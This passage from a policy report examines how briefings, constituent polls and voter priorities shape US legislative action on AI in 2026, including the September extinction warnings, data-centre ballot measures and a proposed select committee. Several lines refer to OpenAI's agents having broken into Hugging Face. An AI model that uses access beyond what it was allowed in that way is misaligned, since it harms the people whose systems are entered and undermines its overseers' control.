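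Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year, with an advocate from a veterans' interest group giving some of the briefings. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 percentage points and the advocate's by 0.7, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance. The result is therefore not firm evidence for the common belief that legislators trust a neutral source more than an advocate.

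Information may also spread from one legislator to another. Across both years combined, legislators who shared an office suite with someone who had been to a briefing were 3.5 percentage points more likely to cosponsor the bill, even without a briefing of their own. Zelizer concludes in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019) that changing one legislator's mind can change the minds of several. But the effect came entirely from the second year. It also appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators ask a colleague when they have to vote.

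In a third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members chose bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Discussion made members of the other party about 4 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill. The estimate is based on only 25 bills, but if it is right, discussion in a bipartisan group can reach members whom one-to-one briefings miss.

Hjort and colleagues found that information could also change what a government does. At a convention in Brasília in 2016, they invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several trials in which the letters had worked. About 38% of the invited mayors came. One to two years later, 32% of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were using such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a mayor's town used them by 10 percentage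 points. The average effect across all invited mayors was about 4 points, because most of them did not attend.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending the letters without presenting the research might have worked as well. The letters were also cheap, and a mayor has far more power to adopt a policy alone than a legislator, who needs colleagues' votes.

### What aides think constituents want

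Information about voters can change a legislator's vote. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who usually make the final recommendation to a member, in August 2016. They asked these staff what constituents thought about gun control, limits on carbon pollution, repealing the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and the minimum wage, then compared the answers with opinion data from the same districts and states.

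The staffers misjudged their constituents' opinions on all five issues, and often thought constituents were more conservative than they were, although 80% of staffers said those opinions were extremely or very important to their advice. Staffers were less accurate if their own views differed from their constituents', or if they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal groups and mass-membership organisations.

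Two experiments within the survey suggest how such contact might mislead staffers. In one, staffers considered a letter from a business more representative of constituents than a letter from an ordinary person. In the other, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues estimated that about 45% of staffers had changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their member. They used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which ones. Only some of the lists include the sensitive statement, and researchers compare the averages. This makes it easier for people to answer honestly, but an estimate from 101 respondents is rough. Fewer than one in ten of the staffers the researchers contacted took part.

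Good local data can correct legislators' mistakes about what their constituents want. *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* describes an experiment from the summer of 2008. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session, then sent the results for each district to a random half of the state's legislators. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

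A later reanalysis shows how easily the detailed findings of such research can change. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) calculated that the effect was nearly twice as large once he allowed for legislators sharing the results with one another. Coppock (2016) then reported, in a correction, that a coding error had affected the paper's results. Zelizer cites both versions and concludes that they provide no evidence of much sharing.

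A legislator who follows a district poll is being responsive but can still be wrong about the policy. For example, a poll can measure support for AI audits, but not how much of the risk an audit would remove.

### Experiments and surveys on AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers and an AI think tank e-mailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and the rest received only a description of the think tank. The e-mails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. Stories were as effective as expert information at engaging legislators, even though AI is a technical subject.

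But Schiff and Schiff measured whether people clicked on links and signed up for or attended a webinar. These actions show interest, which comes before any of the three outcomes. An office that clicks on a story about an unfair algorithm may or may not learn something from it.

Daniel Schiff also worked on *How new issues become polarized*, a 2025 paper on why AI policy, which at first looked bipartisan, might become more partisan. It combines case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois with a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states, fewer than 2% of the country's state legislators. The survey can help describe what legislators think, but it can't show what a briefing would do, because it didn't give information to a randomly chosen group of them. Neither study tested whether information changes a vote on an AI bill.

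### How far the results apply to AI bills

The trials in which information changed decisions took place under favorable conditions. Several good experiments had already shown that tax reminders work, but nobody can run a trial of whether AI audits prevent catastrophes. In the year of Zelizer's first experiment, none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and only one bill in the study drew any votes against it. By contrast, technology companies lobby heavily on AI, and the parties increasingly disagree about it. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous issue.

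These differences suggest that a briefing would have less effect on a major frontier AI vote. But in Zelizer's account, information matters because legislators hold back from supporting bills they are unsure about. Most members know less about frontier AI than about veterans, which is one reason to expect a larger effect. A briefing is therefore most likely to make a difference on technical provisions that neither party has adopted as a cause, such as what counts as a reportable incident.

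Even a small effect can matter when a vote is as close as the House vote on the budget bill that included the ban on state AI laws. But to change a legislator's vote, a briefing on the ban would have had to outweigh everything else in the bill.

The trials also mostly measure whether information influenced legislators. Apart from the bill with the drafting error, they provide little evidence on whether it led to better decisions. A persuasive briefing with a wrong estimate of an audit's cost might change as many votes as an accurate one.

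### How to brief an office

The table lists practices that these studies or experienced practitioners support.

| Practice | Support |
|---|---|
| Brief members on a particular bill they will soon have to decide on | Trials in two state legislatures, though neither compared early briefings with late ones |
| Point out a bill's faults | One bill in one trial |
| Give the member figures for their own district | One trial, using opinion polls |
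| Ask what the office needs, then introduce researchers | One trial in Congress, which changed what offices cited |
| Discuss the bill in a group from both parties | One small trial |
| Show the figures before saying which side they help | Indirect support from the Danish survey |
| Include a story | One trial, which measured only interest |
| Keep documents short and clear | Mostly what policymakers say they prefer |
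| Expand independent research agencies | Advice only |
| Ask for a specific commitment at the end | Advice only |

An aide preparing a member for a vote on AI audits could label two versions of the rule A and B, explain what each would check and how much it would cost, and only then name the companies and colleagues behind each. Hiding the real labels from Danish councillors removed the bias, but nobody tested whether it would return once they learned which side was which.

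District figures could include a local poll on the bill or the number of local employers whose hiring software it would cover. The New Mexico trial supports using a local poll, and it is reasonable to guess that economic figures would have a similar effect.

*Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review of earlier studies, notes that academic research often takes years, while a legislator may have only weeks or months to act. It also recommends clear language and briefs that suit the reader. When researchers showed state policymakers four styles of brief on the same research, the policymakers disagreed about which was most useful, so an aide should ask which format the member prefers rather than rely on a standard one.

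The case for permanent agencies has similar support. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, all the legislators interviewed favoured creating and expanding independent research bodies. They know what they lack, but their agreement doesn't show that such bodies would change their votes. ControlAI's practice of ending each briefing with a request also rests on experience, since no trial has compared briefings with and without a request.

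Legislatures could test many of these ideas cheaply. Zelizer needed a staffer, a list of bills and a random way to choose which legislators heard about which bills. His first experiment used 16 veterans' bills, and legislators in the average state introduced more AI bills than that in the first half of 2026. A research office that can't brief every member on every bill could choose at random which members to brief on each one, then compare the votes of members who were briefed with the votes of those who weren't.

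## AI against other issues in the autumn of 2026

The briefing experiments measured what happens after a legislator agrees to listen. In September 2026 much of Congress suddenly wanted to hear about AI. But the House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and most voters in the coming election cared more about prices, health care and the war in Iran.

### The warning and the calendar

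On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his shares in the company. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

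Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. His colleagues' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

The alarm grew over the following days. On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

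Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Their proposals differed enormously:

- Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later decided to hire an AI aide. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
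- Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

Only the House Republican leadership could schedule any of this for the House floor, but Speaker Mike Johnson chose a narrow bill on data centres for the week of September 14, the last before the recess. He told CNN that if Congress "races in" with an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He suggested that members sit down with the heads of the AI companies instead.

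Some Democrats were in no hurry either. Asked about Coxon, one ranking member (the senior minority member of a committee) told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. That rule of thumb saves a busy office a lot of time, since most extreme predictions are wrong. But it would also lead the office to reject a correct warning about a rare disaster, so the office can't use it to tell whether Coxon is right.

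The same lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better, but said it "would be a waste" to have staff study it in depth if a select committee could "do that work for me". A select committee is a panel that a chamber sets up for a particular subject, usually for a limited time.

### What waiting until January would cost

Johnson had a point about haste. House members had eleven days to examine the ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025, and at least one voted for the bill containing it without knowing it was there. Four days would have allowed even less scrutiny, especially since senators working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic risks had not yet published any text.

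His claim about China is harder to assess because he did not say which measure would make the United States lose the race. Requiring American developers to report incidents would delay them far less than a pause would.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what a delay costs. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1%, and a law would remove 5% of that risk. The law would then save $500 million a year on average, so waiting four months, from mid-September to mid-January, would cost about $170 million. If the extra time made the law remove 6% of the risk instead, it would save another $100 million a year and make up for the wait in under two years. The main danger is that Congress waits four months and then another four. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, complained to Solender that Republicans had done "absolutely nothing the last four years".

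### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is one of political science's best-known explanations of why legislatures take up some problems and leave others alone. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews over four years with officials, congressional aides, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport in Washington.

Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals for years and discard those that are unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to politicians. The politics stream contains elections, changes of leadership and the national mood. An issue advances when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close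 quickly, so advocates need a proposal ready before one opens.

September fits this account quite well. Coxon's warning came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the problem was vivid. Proposals also existed, including the national standards in Obernolte's FRONTIER Act and the laws already in force in California. But political support was missing. The Speaker and President Trump both opposed emergency action, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

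The data-centre bill was a narrow proposal that addressed a familiar problem, rising electricity costs, and members of both parties could campaign on it at home.

The account fits the policy stream less well. Kingdon expected specialists to narrow the options over years of discussion, but members' responses to the same warning ranged from a briefing to a ban. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with the deficit, and that everyone wanted it, including the industry. Guests at Schumer's first forum in 2023 had also readily agreed that government should regulate AI, but did not settle how.

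The election also took members away from Washington and gave Democrats who expected to win a reason to wait until they could write the bill themselves. Kingdon's theory makes these effects easy to miss because it treats elections mainly as openings for change.

A more basic weakness is that an observer can explain almost any failure afterwards by saying a stream was missing. The next Congress will be a fairer test of Kingdon's theory, which predicts that legislation will advance if members still see a serious problem, have agreed on a proposal and face a friendlier leadership.

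### Attention as a scarce resource

*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, starts from the fact that a person can think hard about only a few things at once. A legislature can handle more at once by dividing its work among committees, but its leaders still have to decide what reaches the floor. Most information about most problems therefore has no effect for a long time. When an issue finally gets attention, people often overreact to evidence they had been ignoring.

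Jones and Baumgartner looked for this pattern in decades of US federal budgets. They found far more tiny and far more huge yearly changes in spending on each programme, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve predicts. The changes would roughly follow a bell curve if governments adjusted smoothly to new information. The pattern also grew stronger at later stages of policymaking. Holding a hearing is fairly easy, while a law needs the agreement of committees, two chambers and a president, so pressure can build for years before policy changes.

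This explains why members' attention changed much more than the evidence did in September, which Kingdon's account leaves vague. Coxon gave members little new evidence. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and the Hugging Face break-in was already public. Dozens of members issued statements within days while no bill came close to passing, which the theory also predicts.

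But scarce attention doesn't explain everything. Johnson had heard the warning and disagreed about what to do, and an extra month of session might not have changed his mind. The theory also can't be used to predict when a burst of attention will come or which bill it will advance. Its practical lesson for aides is that they have to do the analysis before attention arrives, because they won't have time afterwards.

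### How AI ranked with voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with others. The most useful figures come from two October polls, both reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,119 adults and let them name several issues as among the most important for their vote. Gallup asked registered voters to rate 11 issues. The table shows the share who called each one "extremely important".

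| Issue | AP-NORC | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | About 50% |
| Health care | 69% | About 50% |
| Iran war | 64% | 47% |
| AI (AP-NORC) or building data centres (Gallup) | 35% | 30% |

Gallup's figures for the economy and health care come from the opening of its release, which Targeted News Service carried. Gallup's own account, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), adds that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. The Pew Research Center got a similar result for the economy, which 84% of registered voters called "very important" to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

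A third of adults named AI, but they did not have to choose it over other issues such as the economy. AP-NORC's figures for the economy, the cost of living (84%), health care, Iran and AI add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of those five.

AI ranks much lower when voters have to choose among issues. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, called AI "literally the bottom option" among the things that decided their votes, at 1% (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

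The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, had similar results. About four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). If each voter could pick only one issue, that leaves at most three in ten for health care, Iran, immigration, AI and everything else combined.

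One exit poll result seems to contradict this. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters said data centres were a top issue for them. The most likely explanation is the question's wording. People tend to say yes when asked whether a particular subject matters to them, and "a top issue" leaves room for several others. For a member who wants to know whether voters will punish a vote on AI, questions that made voters choose between issues are a better guide.

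### Strong opinions that few people vote on

People have opinions about AI even when it ranks low among their concerns. In September Quinnipiac University found that 91% of adults considered AI guardrails important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. According to Mills, voters in the Cygnal survey also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

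These answers are consistent, because a vote for a candidate covers many issues at once, as the House vote on the 2025 budget bill did. Someone who strongly favours AI audits but can't afford groceries will probably vote based on grocery prices. Audits affect the vote only if the candidates are about equal on everything else, disagree about audits, and have told voters so.

Support can also shrink when people learn what they would have to give up. Unlike most poll questions, Quinnipiac's mentions slower development, but it doesn't specify what people would have to wait for. Some of the 86% might answer differently if a cancer drug were delayed, and others might become more supportive after reading about the break-in at Hugging Face.

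Because voters give AI low priority, legislators can vote on an audit bill with less fear of losing their seats, which leaves room for judgement. But they also get little credit for spending months on the bill, and well-funded groups face less resistance from voters.

### Why data centres moved votes

On the same day as the congressional elections, voters in 41 local contests decided whether to limit data centres. Opponents of development won 40, Mills reports. Capital B, a news site that covers Black communities, reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

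In a local ballot measure, people can vote against a data centre without giving up anything on health care or Iran, so the result reflects their opinion even when the issue matters little to them. That is enough to reconcile 40 wins in 41 with AI's 1% in the Cygnal poll. The places that voted were also atypical, because opponents usually have to organise before such a measure gets on the ballot.

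Data centres have other advantages as a political issue. Voters can see the building, read their electricity bill and find out which official approved the permit. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Voters can't see the risk of losing control of a future AI system or identify an official responsible for it, and if the warnings are wrong, they may never find out.

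Opposition also comes from people with very different worries. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, but worry about local data centres was broader. The article quoted a Virginia Republican who thought data centres help the country compete but worried about how much electricity they use.

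Candidates campaigned on data centres. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement comparing the data-centre industry to earlier companies that "left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, 2026). Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

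It is much harder to say that data centres decided those races. About four in ten voters said they meant their vote for Congress to oppose President Trump, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026), and many of them would have backed a Democrat for governor anyway.

Exit polls don't settle whether opposition to data centres swayed votes. In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed data centres in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed local data centres. When a big majority shares an opinion, the winner will usually lead among the people who hold it.

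A legislator should be careful about treating these results as a mandate for frontier AI laws. A town that blocks a data centre protects itself from noise and traffic, but the developer may build elsewhere and train the same model there. Likewise, a safety audit doesn't lower anyone's electricity bill, so a legislator who cares about both the local effects of data centres and the safety of frontier models needs separate legislation for each.

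### Money from the AI industry

Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, gave the industry another way to reach legislators. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It favoured light national rules over separate state laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had put $65 million into its own groups for state races. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

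Leading the Future's initial funding alone would pay for a new Office of Technology Assessment for about a year, by Zach Graves's cost estimate.

Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs, which opposed regulation, struggled to turn their spending into victories as Democrats won control of Congress.

But a group's win-loss record is a crude measure of what its money achieved. A group can have a good record because it backed candidates who were going to win anyway, or a poor one because it spent in close races in a bad year for its party. To find the effect of the spending, researchers would need to know how each race would have gone without it.

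The money may also influence politicians more than voters. In 2024, super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, and few of their advertisements were about cryptocurrency. Other members of Congress could see the risk of opposing the industry, whether or not voters cared about the subject. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026 may make the threat of such spending less frightening, but a member who won narrowly still has to consider it before voting on an AI bill.

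### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others objected in 2023 that warnings about future systems draw attention away from harms that are already happening. If attention is as scarce as Jones and Baumgartner say, this could be a serious drawback of the September alarm.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits. They then asked participants how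 worried they were about various risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern in every group. The sample was large and the assignment was random, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It also helps explain the vote on data centres, since people who read about extinction evidently keep worrying about more immediate problems.

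The experiments don't show what happens inside a legislature. A survey participant can be very worried about two things at once, and AP-NORC's respondents could name three or four important issues, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose. Reading a few headlines is also very different from living through months of coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not how people voted or how legislators spent their time.

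A small piece of evidence from September about legislative time goes against the objection. In the week when extinction was the most discussed AI subject in Washington, the only AI-related bill planned for the House floor was about data centres, a present harm. But Solender makes clear that Johnson was not responding to Coxon with this bill, so it can't show how the alarm affected the agenda. The alarm may have displaced less visible work, such as a week a staffer would have spent on a bill about children's use of chatbots.

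Baumgartner and Jones's Policy Agendas Project already sorts congressional hearings and laws by topic. Researchers could check whether the number of hearings on companion chatbots and hiring software fell after September 8 as the number on loss of control rose. They would have to allow for the election, which reduced hearings on every topic.

Attention to AI's present harms could equally crowd out attention to extreme ones, and other issues could crowd out both. In October, voters in both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran, according to the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026). AI's critics are arguing over a rather small share of Congress's time compared with those issues.

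### After the Democrats' victory

The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will decide which bills it considers. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" and promised to make AI a priority. Democrats will face the partisan split over AI, and they also disagree among themselves.

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Like Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, it would restrict systems that fall short of superintelligence. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason warned in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If the list of precursor traits covers products that people already use, losing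 those products is one of the bill's harms.

In November, Casar called a narrower measure a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and would leave most existing products unaffected. But developers already use AI in their research, so legislators would have to specify how much AI help the ban allows.

Even with control of both chambers, Democrats can't pass such laws alone, because they would need 60 votes in the Senate and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Reuters quoted Trump in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A bill on audits or incident reports has a better chance than a ban, but the bill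 more likely to pass may not be the one that would do more good.

A new House AI caucus could help members prepare. A caucus is an informal group that can't approve bills, but it can brief its members and find cosponsors from the other party. In Zelizer's experiments, a caucus of state legislators did both, with small but measurable effects.

### The case for and against a select committee

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI during the September alarm. Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Jeffries had not decided at the time, but most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of succeeding.

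The main argument for a select committee is that nobody in Congress is responsible for AI as a whole. eNCA notes that AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so the work falls to committees that rarely act together. A select committee could hire a few people who understand frontier models and keep them working on AI for two years. With subpoena power, it could also obtain records of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, some of which state reporting laws may not cover.

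The strongest objection, which some members raised privately with Solender, is that the panel might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. This is partly a matter of pride, but a health committee does know more about the benefits of screening software than a general AI committee would. Select committees also usually can't send bills to the floor, so the existing committees would keep their power to block bills.

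They can cooperate, however. The House created a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, by 365 votes to 65. In March 2024 its chair and senior Democrat introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 two days later, and it became law in April. But the two parties already agreed about China, and they do not agree about AI.

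House Democrats created a select committee on climate change in 2019, and it published a plan of more than 500 pages the next year. Republicans let the committee lapse when they won the House. An AI committee that one party sees as the other's project could also lapse in 2029, and its staff would take their knowledge with them.

Giving one committee too much power is also dangerous. From 1946 to 1977, a joint committee dominated nuclear policy in Congress and mostly promoted nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that critics made progress once other committees began holding hearings. A single AI committee could become just as attached to the AI industry, or strongly hostile to it, and other members of Congress would have less reason to check its work.

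If the committee were told to study AI in general, it might produce another long list of benefits and risks, as the House task force did in 2024. It would be more useful to ask for the estimates that other committees lack, such as how much of the risk an audit would remove and how long the audit would delay new models. Giving each party an equal number of members, as on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, would make the answers harder for either party to dismiss.

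The anonymous ranking member may well be chairing a committee in January. A select committee could do much of the research on AI for that lawmaker. But as chair, the lawmaker would still decide which AI bills get a hearing, and would need at least one aide who could judge whether the research was any good.
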